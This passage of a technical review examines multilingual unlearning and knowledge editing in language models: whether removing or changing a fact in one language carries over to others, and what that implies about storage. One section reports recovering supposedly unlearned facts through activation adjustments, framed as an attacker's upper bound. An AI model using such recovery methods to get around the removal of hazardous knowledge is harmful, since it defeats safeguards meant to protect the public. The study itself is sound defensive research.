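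Cho and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of answers. They draw 100 answers per question from the unlearned model and 100 from the retain-only model, then measure the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. By this measure, many methods that scored well on forget quality left the model further from the retain-only model than it was before unlearning. The comparison would probably detect a sudden switch to Chinese, but it would not show whether the Chinese answers were correct.

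*OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared 16 metrics and rated extraction strength and exact memorization as particularly reliable. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest. Both metrics depend on the wording of the reference answer, so neither would count a correct answer in the wrong language.

### Controls for a claim about storage

A result needs the following controls before it can count as evidence about how a model stores facts:

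- A retain-only model taught in the same languages as the unlearned model. The reference model in *μ²-Bench* also learned the retained facts in the held-out languages, so it is not a clean comparison there.
- Recall well above the retain-only level before removal, in every language where the researchers claim that a fact survived or disappeared.
- Similar retained facts, like those in CLLPU's matched pairs, tested in every query language.
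- Equal forgetting in the removal language whenever the claim compares methods, models or languages.
- A judge that accepts a correct answer in any language, together with a record of which language the model used. Researchers should also request the answer in a second language.
- Results for each fact across languages, as well as an average for each language.
- Enough questions and repeated runs to separate a real difference from two or three lucky answers.
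- A test for information that remains inside the model, which scores on answers cannot detect.

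## What changes inside the model after removal

Some researchers have examined a model's internal states to find out whether a removed fact is still there. Some compare these states before and after ordinary unlearning. Others try to delete what the states have in common across several languages, then check whether the fact disappears in all of them.

### Late changes after ordinary unlearning

Qwen performed better when told to answer in the taught language, and these gains correlated moderately with unlearning transfer. Xiang and colleagues inferred from these results that questions in different languages reach a shared internal representation.

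Their results for models taught in several languages fit this idea. When Qwen had learned the facts in English but not in German, removing them in German lowered its English score by 15 to 24 points. When it had also learned them in German, the drop was 38 to 47 points. An extra path to a shared fact would explain the larger drop. If each language had a separate copy, the drop should, if anything, have been smaller.

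Xiang and colleagues compared the model's internal state at the last token of an English question with its state for the same question in another language. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Similarity stayed high through most of the layers, then fell sharply as the model prepared to answer in the language of the question. It fell much less when they told the model to answer in English.

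Removal in English hardly changed this pattern in the early and middle layers. The states for a single question before and after removal were also nearly the same through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged after that, although Chinese changed somewhat more in the earlier layers than the other languages. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly leaves the shared representation alone and acts on the layers that turn it into words.

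They also caution that similar states do not prove that the model is retrieving or using the same facts. Even unrelated questions produced high similarity, so only the relative changes mean much. A high similarity can also hide the loss of a fact. If the part of a state that carries a particular fact accounts for 1% of its squared length and is at right angles to the rest, deleting that part would lower the similarity only from 1 to $\sqrt{0.99}$, or about 0.995, so the fact could be gone with almost no visible change in the curve.

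One would also expect late divergence from almost any retraining. The procedure updated every layer, and each layer passes its changes to the next, so small differences tend to build up with depth. The late layers may also store part of the fact, since Fierro and colleagues found that feed-forward layers near the end help extract the answer.

Xiang and colleagues also report that the unlearned model's states did not return to those of the original model, which had not yet learned about any of the authors. They take this as further evidence that the knowledge is suppressed or reorganized. But the unlearned model still knows 198 of the 200 authors. A retain-only model would differ from the original for the same reason, so even perfect erasure would leave a similar distance.

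### Recovering removed facts

The recovery test mentioned earlier, which restored about 50% of the removed knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, is much stronger evidence. Xiang and colleagues adjusted only the model's activations, not its weights, and they calculated the adjustment from questions about other authors, so it contained no information about the removed ones. Unlearning must therefore have suppressed the recovered facts while leaving them in the model. Random adjustments of the same size recovered much less, so simply disturbing the model doesn't explain the recovery.

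The adjustment may have cancelled the "I don't know" answers that DPO had trained, but that can't be the whole explanation for its effect. To see whether the effect was specific to DPO, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma with two methods that do not train refusals. They recovered 42% to 81% after gradient ascent, depending on the language, and 51% to 69% after NPO.

These figures are upper bounds, because Xiang and colleagues wanted to know the most an attacker could extract and chose the settings that worked best on the removed facts themselves. Some of the recovered answers may be guesses, since a model that stops refusing will start guessing again, but guessing could not plausibly account for 90%. The half not recovered from Qwen is harder to interpret. Those facts may have been erased, or a different adjustment might have brought them back.

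Adjustments calculated from English questions and from Chinese questions each worked in all five languages, and the Chinese one recovered 38% to 68% in Qwen. Some of the changes unlearning made to the model therefore affect all five languages. The model may still have a separate record of each fact for each language, because a single block could prevent it from using all five records.

This makes the earlier transfer results weaker evidence about how models store facts. Removing facts in English lowered Qwen's Turkish score by 55 points, but much of that drop may have come from the block carrying over to Turkish.

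### Deleting what languages have in common

Lizzo and Heck tried to target the shared structure directly. Their method, UNLEARN, looks for directions in the weights that are tied to the facts and subtracts them. Their later paper explains the procedure in more detail.

The first step trains a small matrix $T$ to produce the answers the model should forget. Training proceeds one layer at a time, with the others frozen. The matrix has low rank, so it can act along only a few directions.

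The second step separates those directions from the ones used for related tasks. If $t$ is a direction for the target task and $o_1, \ldots, o_N$ are directions for related tasks, the method subtracts the overlap:

$$t' = t - \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{t \cdot o_j}{o_j \cdot o_j}\, o_j$$

In the last step, the method subtracts a mixture of the original matrix and the separated one, $T'$, from the model's weights $W$:

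$$W' = W - \alpha T' - (1-\alpha)T$$

A higher $\alpha$ gives more protection to related tasks.

Lizzo and Heck found these directions for the same facts in each language and split them into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder specific to each. Deleting the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language while keeping most of its general ability. Deleting one language's remainder made the model forget the facts in that language and modestly reduced its general ability there, but hardly affected the other languages. Lizzo and Heck show these results in a chart and don't give the numbers.

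We would expect this pattern if facts had a shared core with language-specific parts. Deleting one language-specific remainder disabled the facts in its language even though the shared part was still there, so the shared part alone was not enough to answer in that language. Each language may store some of the fact separately, or it may have its own way of retrieving or expressing the fact.

Lizzo and Heck also plotted the directions for different languages on a two-dimensional map, where they overlap considerably. This is weaker evidence than the deletions, because such maps distort distances and an overlap does not show what the directions do.

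### From English to Spanish and Hindi

Lizzo and Heck also used UNLEARN for ordinary removal in one language, without first isolating a shared part. The next table shows the results for Llama 3 after removal in English. Since a p-value does not measure how much a model forgot, the table also gives the gap between truth-ratio distributions that each p-value implies. The conversion uses the formula given earlier and assumes TOFU's standard 400 questions for a forget set of this size.

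| Query language | p-value after removal | Gap before removal | Gap after removal | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 97% |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 86% |
| Romanized Hindi | 0.174 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 78% |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 0.040 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 69% |

Script may matter, but its effect was smaller than the pass/fail results of Lizzo and Heck's test make it look. Romanized Hindi passed and Devanagari failed, although removal in English closed 70% of the gap in romanized Hindi and 68% in Devanagari, compared with 76% in English and 72% in Spanish. Aya 23 shows the same pattern, at 75% for romanized Hindi and 71% for Devanagari.

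Llama 3 also lost nearly a third of its general ability in Devanagari, so damage could account for some of the change there. Removal in Hindi had less effect on English, where it closed about 55% of the gap and also reduced the model's general ability by nearly a third. Transfer was uneven, but removal in either language changed the answers in the other.

### Several removal languages and newer models

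Lizzo and Heck then removed the facts in every language except one and tested the model in the language they had left out. They report that, for every language left out, this worked better than removing the facts in any other single language. In Llama 4, for example, the Spanish p-value was 0.423 after the joint removal, compared with 0.218 after the best removal in one other language. For Hindi, the values were 0.123 and 0.085.

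Joint removal did not help in every case. For Spanish in Aya 23, it gave a p-value of 0.165, below the 0.248 from removal in English alone. For Italian in Magistral, a newer model from Mistral, the two methods were practically equal. The Hindi test is also less demanding than it sounds, because the joint removal included romanized Hindi, which is the same language written in Latin letters.

Joint removal could work better because it makes what the languages share easier to find, as Lizzo and Heck suggest. It could also help by covering more wordings of each fact, or more of the paths to it. Joint removal would also work better if the model stored separate records reached by a common path, so the improvement is weak evidence of how many records there are.

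They also compared older and newer models and concluded that transfer improves as models become better at handling several languages, but the figures for Llama are mixed. After removal in English, the p-value in Devanagari rose from 0.040 in Llama 3 to 0.085 in Llama 4, still below their threshold for passing. In romanized Hindi it fell below the threshold, from 0.174 to 0.095. General ability held up better in Llama 4, at 79% for Devanagari and 96% for romanized Hindi.

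The comparison between Magistral and its predecessor Mixtral has a more serious problem. In all nine combinations of removal and query language among English, Spanish and Italian, Magistral's p-value is exactly 0.010 higher than Mixtral's. Nine separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amount. Magistral's p-values before any removal are also about 0.01 in these three languages, while those of the other multilingual models are below $10^{-11}$ in every language. Lizzo and Heck do not explain this, and until they do, the improvement in these languages should be disregarded.

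The results for Mixtral are also inconsistent. One table in the January paper gives a p-value of 0.334 for removal and testing in English, and another gives 0.215.

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy*, which appeared in October 2026, is not a replication of Lizzo and Heck's January study. They state in its appendix that the results come from that study, and the main table of results is the same. The transliteration results discussed earlier also come from those experiments. The October paper adds that bilingual reviewers checked 400 translated examples in each language and found that 93% to 99% preserved the facts. It also describes TOFU's test as a comparison with a retain-only model, which supports reading the January p-values that way.

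### Confining removal to one middle layer

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) present MUTE, a framework that updates a single layer in the part of the model where languages seem to converge. They used high-school chemistry questions to represent the hazardous knowledge to be removed, and history and law questions to represent the knowledge to be kept.

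MUTE scores each layer in two ways. The first score measures how similarly the layer arranges the same questions in different languages. The second measures how far the layer groups text by language:

$$\text{LRDS} = \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{same language}] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{different languages}]$$

Here $S$ is the similarity between the states for two texts with different meanings. A score near zero means that the layer's states for two unrelated English texts are no more similar than those for an unrelated English and Hindi text. MUTE selects layers where alignment between languages is above average and the second score is close to its minimum. How close depends on a multiplier that Li and colleagues chose for each model by looking at the curves. In Llama 3.1, MUTE selected layers 8 to 23 of 32.

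The model was first trained on every question in all seven test languages. Chemistry knowledge was then removed using examples in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and the model was tested to see whether the removal extended to German, French, Hindi and Italian. The table shows average accuracy across the seven languages. The SLUG method makes one large update to a single layer.

| Method and layer | In the selected region | Chemistry | History and law |
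|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | | 75% | 59% |
| RMU, layer 2 | No | 1% | 22% |
| RMU, layer 9 | Yes | 1% | 55% |
| RMU, layer 16 | Yes | 0% | 57% |
| RMU, layer 30 | No | 74% | 59% |
| SimNPO, layer 3 | No | 1% | 60% |
| SimNPO, layer 9 | Yes | 0% | 59% |
| SimNPO, layer 30 | No | 69% | 58% |
| SLUG, layer 9 | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| SLUG, layer 20 | Yes | 35% | 31% |

With RMU at layer 9, chemistry accuracy fell to 2% or less in every language, including the four not used for removal. Italian accuracy on history and law hardly changed, from 62% to 61%, but it fell to zero with RMU at layer 2. The choice of languages made little difference at layer 9, since removal in German, French and Italian gave almost the same averages.

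Removing the chemistry knowledge without using German examples still stopped the model from answering the chemistry questions in German, though it could still answer most of the history and law questions in German. The model had learned the chemistry questions in both German and English, so it could have stored the German answers separately. At least part of the processing behind the chemistry answers must therefore have been shared between the two languages.

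The results do not show that targeting the shared region made the difference. SimNPO did as well at layer 3, outside the region, as at layer 9. In Qwen2.5, MUTE selected layers 19 to 24 as the region. RMU lowered chemistry accuracy to 2% at layer 12, outside the region, but only to 16% at layer 19. Accuracy on history and law was similar at the two layers, at 12% and 13% respectively. At layer 23, also inside the region, chemistry accuracy fell only from 43% to 34%. Li and colleagues classify layer 23 as a deep layer where removal fails.

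The comparison with ordinary unlearning also changes both the algorithm and the choice of layers. Applying gradient ascent to every layer in English, Spanish and Portuguese at a high learning rate reduced chemistry accuracy to 1%, but also cut history and law to 20%. A lower rate left chemistry at 56%. MUTE did better than gradient ascent, but RMU or SimNPO applied to every layer might have done equally well.

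After gradient ascent in Hindi alone, chemistry accuracy fell from 64% to 2% in Hindi and did not change in the other six languages. The model therefore kept whatever it used to answer chemistry questions in those languages. As in other parallel teaching experiments, the results don't show whether the training erased a separate Hindi record of the facts or blocked access from Hindi to a shared record.

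The failures at layer 30 are compatible with the finding by Xiang and colleagues that unlearning shows up mainly in late layers. Their study measured how the model's states changed after an update to all its weights, and a small change to an early layer can have its largest effect much later. MUTE tests whether changing the weights of one layer is enough for unlearning.

### Whether chemistry was erased

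Li and colleagues argue that MUTE removes the knowledge itself, because the model's internal states no longer point to the correct answer. They read those states with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. For English chemistry questions, the probability of the correct answer was 23% before they taught the model the questions and 29% afterwards. Unlearning with RMU at layer 9 reduced it to 1.5%. The probability barely changed for history and law questions.

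A model that has forgotten chemistry should still give each of the four answer options about 25%. The much lower reading of 1.5% suggests that the internal states no longer led to the answer options in the normal way, which is the effect RMU is designed to have.

The unlearned model got about 1% of the chemistry questions right, while random guessing would get about 25%. Even the original Llama 3.1 scored only 6%, so a low score evidently reflects trouble producing an answer in the expected form as well as a lack of knowledge. A retain-only model trained on history and law would probably at least pick an option. Comparing the unlearned model with the original therefore can't show that unlearning produced the right level of ignorance.

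The logit lens is also a poor measure of what the model knows. Teaching raised the model's accuracy on English chemistry questions from 12% to 86%, but raised the logit lens reading only from 23% to 29%. The lens also misses information that the final output step does not use. Reisizadeh and colleagues found facts in RMU models using decoders trained to detect them, and such a decoder would be a better test of MUTE.

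Another difficulty is that chemistry is easy to tell apart from history and law. A model could pass the tests just by detecting in its middle layers that a question is about chemistry and then disrupting the answer. This would work in every language that shares the detection step, even if the individual facts were intact and stored separately for each language. The tests would be harder to pass this way if they also checked that the model retained a neighbouring part of chemistry.

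### Storing a fact or carrying it

It is unclear whether Lizzo and Heck's deletions and MUTE change the part of the model that stores a fact or a part that only carries information needed to retrieve it. A model could have a separate record of an author's birthplace for each language but only one mechanism for recognizing the author. Deleting that mechanism would stop the model from giving the birthplace in any language, even though every record remained. The result would look the same as deleting one shared record.

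If a model keeps its other knowledge after unlearning, it has not lost anything it needs for every task, such as the ability to read or form sentences. But it could have lost either the facts about the removed authors or a mechanism that recognizes only those authors, since neither loss would have to harm general ability.

UNLEARN's formula also makes it unclear whether the method removes a fact or only cancels the model's answer. The matrix $T$ is newly trained to produce the answers, so its directions can produce them but may not be the ones the model uses. The method then subtracts $T$ from the weights, which could cancel the correct answer even if the model stores the fact elsewhere. Deleting only what the model's own weights contain along $T$'s directions would avoid some of this problem.

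The table lists tests that could help distinguish the two possibilities. In each test, the researchers would first delete the part the languages share.

| Test | If the deleted part stored the facts | If it only carried them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in every language | The facts are missing everywhere | The facts are missing everywhere |
| Retrain briefly on some of the facts, then ask about the others | The others stay near the retain-only level | Many of the others return |
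| Train a decoder on the model's remaining states | It does no better than on a retain-only model | It may find the facts |
| Transfer the deleted part to a model that never learned the facts | The second model may gain the facts | The second model gains nothing useful |

Only the first test resembles what Lizzo and Heck report, and it cannot distinguish the two. The transfer test would have to use part of the model's own weights, because a matrix trained on the answers would contain those answers anyway. A failed transfer would also be hard to interpret, since the second model might lack something it needs to use the record.

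The recovery experiment by Xiang and colleagues is closer to the second and third tests, because it tests for facts that remain after the answers have disappeared. After ordinary unlearning, many did remain. Repeating the experiment after deleting Lizzo and Heck's shared part would directly test their interpretation. If an adjustment calculated from other authors brought the facts back, they could not have been stored only in the shared part. If it did not, erasure would be more plausible, though a different adjustment might still recover them.

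## Edits and neuron studies of facts learned in pretraining

Most of the experiments so far removed facts that researchers had added in brief fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues used real events, but they also taught them to the model this way. In pretraining data, an ordinary fact appears in many documents, often in several languages, so the model may store it in more places than a fact learned from a few uniform examples.

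A few researchers have removed knowledge that a model acquired in pretraining and then asked the model about it in another language. Choi and colleagues did this with 32 facts, but most of these studies removed knowledge about fictional characters and real people.

### Removing Harry Potter and real people

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, using text in which generic expressions replaced names and terms from the stories. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested this model in Spanish and Russian. They measured familiarity, a GPT-4 rating of how much a model's continuation of a prompt draws on the Harry Potter world. In English, the unlearned model scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original model's score. It also scored below the original in Spanish and Russian, and Lynch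 and colleagues read this as meaningful generalization across languages. They caution that the original Llama 2 was weak in both languages, so it had little familiarity to lose.

The unlearned model still contained much of the original's information about the books. It did slightly better than the original on short trivia questions in English, and for easy questions a simple classifier could predict the right answer from its internal states as accurately as from the original's. The low familiarity in Spanish may only mean that the model had learned to avoid the names in the stories, most of which are the same in Spanish.

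Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, removed information about real but lesser-known people, such as the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, from Llama 2. They trained on each person's English Wikipedia page, removed two people at a time, and then asked the model about them in English, Spanish and French. The score in the table combines how little the answer overlaps with the correct one and GPT-4's judgment of whether it reveals any of the removed information. A score of 100 means complete forgetting.

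| Method | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to act as if the people were unknown | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 88 | 87 | 81 |
| NPO with a retain term | 80 | 81 | 79 |
| Training on refusals | 84 | 85 | 88 |
| Liu and colleagues' own method | 86 | 84 | 87 |

The scores are about as high in Spanish and French as in English, but Liu and colleagues give no Spanish or French scores from before the removal, and a model that could never answer these questions in Spanish would score well too. A model that has kept every fact can also score well in another language. The method in the first row only adds an instruction to the prompt and changes no weights, yet it produced the highest Spanish score of any method they tried. Its English score fell from 83 to 5 when they put a long series of ordinary questions and answers before the question.

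In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 famous people, including Stephen King, and kept only questions that Llama 3 8B could answer. They then tried nine attacks to recover removed facts, one of which was asking in French, German or Spanish. Asking in another language was not among the four attacks that stood out as effective, which included offering multiple-choice options and asking a question whose answer was the person's name. After NPO on all the weights, overlap with the correct answers fell from 76 to 21 on plain questions and from 78 to 25 on the nine attacks combined.

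These results agree with the fine-tuning experiments in which removal in English carried over to other languages in Latin script. They give almost no information about more distant languages, because only the Russian test involved another script, and Llama 2 knew too little Russian for it to be a strong test.

### Changing a fact instead of removing it

Model editing is another way to study facts learned in pretraining. Researchers replace one fact with another in English, for example changing Mozart's birthplace from Salzburg to Lyon, and then ask the model for his birthplace in Hebrew. If the model answers "Lyon" in Hebrew, its answer must depend on something that the edit changed.

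Ifergan and colleagues applied this test to models that had received no instruction training, so the facts came from pretraining. They collected about 35,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, in 13 languages and seven scripts. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence with three wordings, which native speakers or professional translators checked. For each language, they picked 500 facts that the model knew and replaced each answer with a false but plausible one.

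They distinguish consistency from representation sharing. Let $K_a$ be the facts that a model answers correctly in language $a$, and let $E_{a \to b}$ be the facts for which an edit in language $a$ makes the model give the new answer in language $b$. Then

$$C(a,b) = \frac{|K_a \cap K_b|}{|K_a|}, \qquad S(a,b) = \frac{|E_{a \to a} \cap E_{a \to b}|}{|E_{a \to a}|}.$$

Consistency, $C$, is the share of facts known in one language that the model also knows in the other. Sharing, $S$, is the share of successful edits that carry over to the other language. It excludes edits that failed in the language they were made in, because those could be mistaken for evidence of separate storage.

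| Model and languages | Consistency | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, pairs with different scripts | 36% | 8.4% |
| Mistral, pairs with the same script | 54.7% | 37.6% |
| Mistral with extra Hebrew training, English to Hebrew | 18% | 6% |
| Mistral with extra Hebrew training, Hebrew to English | 13% | 10% |

Script was the dominant factor in whether edits carried over between languages in every model. Edits spread well among English, French, Italian and Spanish, and among Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, but much less between the two groups. BLOOM had the highest transfer between languages with different scripts, but on average fewer than one edit in ten carried over. There were exceptions, such as the 28% of Italian edits in BLOOM that carried over to Hindi. The three editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87, so the pattern does not depend on one algorithm.

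The gap between the two columns somewhat overstates how few facts are shared between languages. Ifergan and colleagues edited facts that the model answered correctly in the edit language, whether or not it did so in the other one. BLOOM answered only about 36% of them correctly in a language with a different script. If edits carried over only for those facts, about 23% of the facts it answered correctly in both languages would count as shared. The same calculation for Mistral within a script gives 69%, so the effect of script remains large.

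Some of that effect may come from spelling. An edit that makes the model more likely to produce the letters "Lyon" after Mozart's name will also count as shared with French, where both names are spelled the same. In Russian, the model has to recognize a different spelling of Mozart's name and produce the new answer in Cyrillic. Ifergan and colleagues accepted only exact matches, and they suspect that the way models split text into tokens contributes to the grouping by script.

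### Agreement without a shared record

A model's answers can match across languages just because the same facts are famous everywhere. Suppose a model stores what it learns in English and Hausa separately, and that 100 of 1,000 facts are famous. In each language, it has a 90% chance of learning each famous fact and a 5% chance of learning each obscure one. It will then have learned about 135 facts in each language and 83 in both, so consistency will be 62% even though the two languages share no records. An edit in English would leave all the Hausa answers unchanged.

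The results for Cyrillic languages show a similar mismatch. Ifergan and colleagues found higher consistency between Cyrillic and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic languages, but more edits carried over within the Cyrillic group. Consistency between the scripts also depended on direction, as a model that knew a fact in a Cyrillic language knew it in a Latin-script language 40–60% of the time, but the reverse held only 10–20% of the time. Ifergan and colleagues suggest that knowledge transfers more easily from Cyrillic to Latin. The definition of consistency offers a simpler explanation, because $C(a,b)/C(b,a) = |K_b|/|K_a|$. If a model knows three or four times as many facts in Latin-script languages, this imbalance follows however it stores them.

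Low consistency also means a user's choice of language matters a great deal. On average, four of the models got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one. According to the abstract, full sharing across languages could raise performance in the best language by up to 150%, but going from 27.6% to 42.5% is a gain of about 54%.

### What an edit writes into the model

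To see what a failed transfer means, it helps to know what an editor actually changes. ROME, one of the methods that Ifergan and colleagues used, treats a feed-forward layer as a memory. The layer receives a vector $k$, the key, which represents the subject as the model has processed it so far. The layer's weights $W$ turn the key into a value, $Wk$, with information about the subject. ROME looks for a value $v_1^*$ that leads the model to answer "Lyon" and adds a correction to the weights:

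$$\Delta W = r_1 \frac{k_1^\top C^{-1}}{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_1}, \qquad r_1 = v_1^* - Wk_1$$

Here $C$ is a matrix, not the consistency score. It summarizes the keys the layer usually receives, so that the correction disturbs other facts as little as possible. When the English question arrives with key $k_1$, the correction adds exactly $r_1$. A Hebrew question arrives with its own key, $k_2$, and receives only a fraction of the change:

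$$\Delta W k_2 = \alpha r_1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_1}$$

The fraction $\alpha$ depends on how similar the two keys are, not on what the layer returned for either question before the edit, so it gives no direct information about the old record. A new English entry can override a separate, intact Hebrew record if the keys are similar, but if they differ, an edit can fail to change the Hebrew answer even when both questions use a common record in another layer.

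Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured this fraction in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. In Llama, $\alpha$ for German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, whereas for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. Under ROME's assumptions about storage, keys this different amount to separate entries, because an editor can change one without changing the other. But Verma and colleagues use those assumptions to describe what the method writes, not to fully explain recall. They add that the model may store the fact somewhere other than the edited layer, and that their results do not rule out shared representations.

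They also tested whether better-matched keys would help by training Llama to represent the same subject similarly in different languages, then repeating the English edits. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the old one. AlphaEdit is a newer editing method designed to better protect existing knowledge.

| Query language | AlphaEdit | ROME | ROME after alignment | $\alpha$ before | $\alpha$ after |
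|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 51 | No figure | 1 | 1 |
| German | 90 | 73 | 61 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Hindi | 59 | 50 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Urdu | 54 | 47 | 59 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Chinese | 58 | 34 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

The AlphaEdit column supports the older finding that English edits weaken in distant languages. It doesn't isolate the effect of script, because German shares the Latin script with English and is also its closest relative in the group. The score is also much looser than an exact match. A model with no information about Mozart's birthplace would rank the new answer above the old one about half the time by chance, so the Hindi, Urdu and Chinese figures could reflect very little transfer. The ROME column is even harder to interpret, because the edits were made in English but seemed to work better in German.

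Alignment raised $\alpha$ greatly in all four languages, but the scores went up in two, stayed level in Hindi and fell in German. Similar keys are evidently not enough. Verma and colleagues trace the remaining problem to the direction of the change. Let $r_2$ be the change that an edit made in the query language would write, and split it into a part along the English change and a part at right angles to it, $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^\perp$. The squared distance between what the query language needs and what it receives is then

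$$\frac{\|r_2 - \alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}.$$

For German before alignment, the reported averages give about 0.07 for the first term and 0.83 for the second. Most of the change a German edit would make is therefore in a direction the English edit cannot produce. Picking the best layer separately for each of 82 facts reduced this mismatch only slightly.

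The mismatch does not necessarily mean that the model keeps separate records, because one edit has to make it produce an English answer and the other a German one. The edits could therefore differ even if the underlying record were shared. The size of the gap between them is also a poor predictor of whether an edit transfers. By the formula above, alignment slightly reduced the gap for German, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the German score fell. For Urdu, the gap increased from 0.81 to 0.97, yet the score rose. Across individual facts, Verma and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the size of the gap and how much less an English edit achieved than a native one.

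Some editing methods may improve on these results. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its method, LangEdit, can spread from one language to others.

### What edits can show that removals cannot

A successful edit is easier to identify than successful unlearning because it makes the model give a specific new answer, such as "Lyon". If the model no longer gives the original answer in Hebrew after unlearning, the cause may be refusal or general damage, but neither would make it answer "Lyon". When an edit in English produces that answer in Hebrew, the two languages must share some part of the recall process. Researchers can also recognize the result without a retain-only model, so the test is practical for facts learned in pretraining.

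Editing is much less informative about the original record. ROME adds a correction to the old weights, and subtracting it would bring Salzburg back, so an edit can succeed without locating or erasing the old record. An edit that transfers shows that questions in both languages can reach the new entry, and one that doesn't shows that the old answer is still reachable by at least one route.

Ifergan and colleagues report that edited models kept more than 70% accuracy, on average, on questions about unrelated facts that they had answered correctly before the edits. The edits were therefore fairly specific, but they also changed some answers about other facts.

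### Tracing facts to Wikipedia

Zhao and colleagues took a different approach and left the model unchanged. They looked for facts that multilingual BERT, a model from 2018, could complete correctly, then compared the neurons that were most active for each fact in different languages. They sorted facts into three categories:

- Independent facts activate different neurons in different languages, as one would expect from separate copies.
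- Shared facts activate similar neurons, and the model could have read them in each of the languages.
- Transferred facts also have a cross-lingual representation, but they do not appear in the model's training text for the language of the question.

Zhao and colleagues compared the 50 most active neurons for each fact across languages and found modest overlap. The average similarity, measured as the number of neurons in common divided by the number in either set, was 0.24, or about 19 of the 50. English and Chinese scored 0.21, or about 17, although a few facts had much more similar patterns, often because the two languages used the same word, such as "Google". They found no clear regional groups and concluded that sharing depends largely on the individual fact.

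Neuron activity alone cannot show how a fact is stored. Two questions could activate the same neurons just because both concern a politician, and two different sets of neurons could lead to the same stored record. The search for transferred facts adds evidence about what the model had read, which activity patterns do not provide.

That search was possible because multilingual BERT was trained on Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues obtained copies of Wikipedia from just before the model's release, removed lists and tables, and divided the articles into passages of at most 512 tokens. They counted a fact as present in a language if its subject and answer appeared together in a passage in that language. If the model got a fact right in a language where it was absent, the fact was a candidate for transfer.

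Most of the candidates were easy to guess. The model could complete "Sega Sports R&D is owned by" by copying part of the name, and it could infer from the name Go Hyeon-jeong that her native language was Korean. Only a small share, such as the fact that *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC, offered no such clue. The languages with some of these harder facts included Albanian, Slovenian and Galician. Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer happens but is limited.

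The search could count a fact as present when it wasn't, because a passage can mention a person and a city without saying that the person was born there. It could also miss a sentence that states the fact, because Slovenian changes the endings of names according to grammar and the search might look only for the exact form. The category also leaves out many cases in which transfer might have helped. If a fact appeared once in Albanian and thousands of times in English, the model may have learned it mostly from English, but the search would still count it as present in Albanian.

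Low scores in this study don't always mean that a model lacked the facts. Multilingual BERT completed 17% of the facts correctly in Italian and only 1.3% in Japanese, but when the answer was a single token, it got 15% right in both languages. Far fewer of the Japanese answers were single tokens, which suggests that much of the difference came from the difficulty of producing longer answers.

### A common code for subjects and relations

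In the three-step account of recall, the model extracts the answer at the last token of the prompt. Fierro and colleagues copied that token's state from English prompts into prompts in other languages. The result depended on the layer, which shows what the state contains at each stage. They studied XGLM and EuroLLM, which read the prompt and write the answer with the same network, and mT5, which uses a separate part of the network for each. The examples in the table illustrate the results for XGLM and EuroLLM.

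| English prompt that supplied the state | Prompt that received it | Stage of processing | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | Middle layers | "París" |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Italia es" (the capital of Italy is) | Shortly before extraction | "Rome" |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Italia es" | After extraction | "Paris" |

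At the first stage, the transplanted state carried the relation, a request for a capital, but the model still answered in Spanish. At a slightly later stage, the state also carried the output language, so the model named Italy's capital in English. By the last stage, the state already contained the answer to the English question. In mT5, the relation and the language appeared at about the same time, so Fierro and colleagues could not tell whether the model represents them separately.

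The second case is the most relevant to storage. A state formed while reading English could extract a fact about Italy from a Spanish representation of "Italia". This is why Fierro and colleagues call the representations of subject and relation largely language-independent. (Zhao and colleagues use the same term in almost the opposite sense, for facts that each language represents separately.)

This shows that the two languages use a common code, but two separate records can use the same code. The model might look up "Italy" and "Italia" in different places and write the result in the same form each time. It could then use either one to answer an English request. This would also fit the editing results, because changing the entry for an English name would often leave the entry for the same name in another script unchanged. But the editing results could equally reflect the limits of the editing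 methods, so the combined evidence is suggestive at best.

The evidence for a common code also comes from the most favorable cases, because the study used only facts the models answered correctly. For EuroLLM, that left 2,332 examples in English but 42 in Japanese. Fierro and colleagues excluded Japanese, Hebrew and Farsi from their analysis of that model because they had too few examples. A code that works between English and Spanish might work less well for facts the model can't reliably recall in Japanese.

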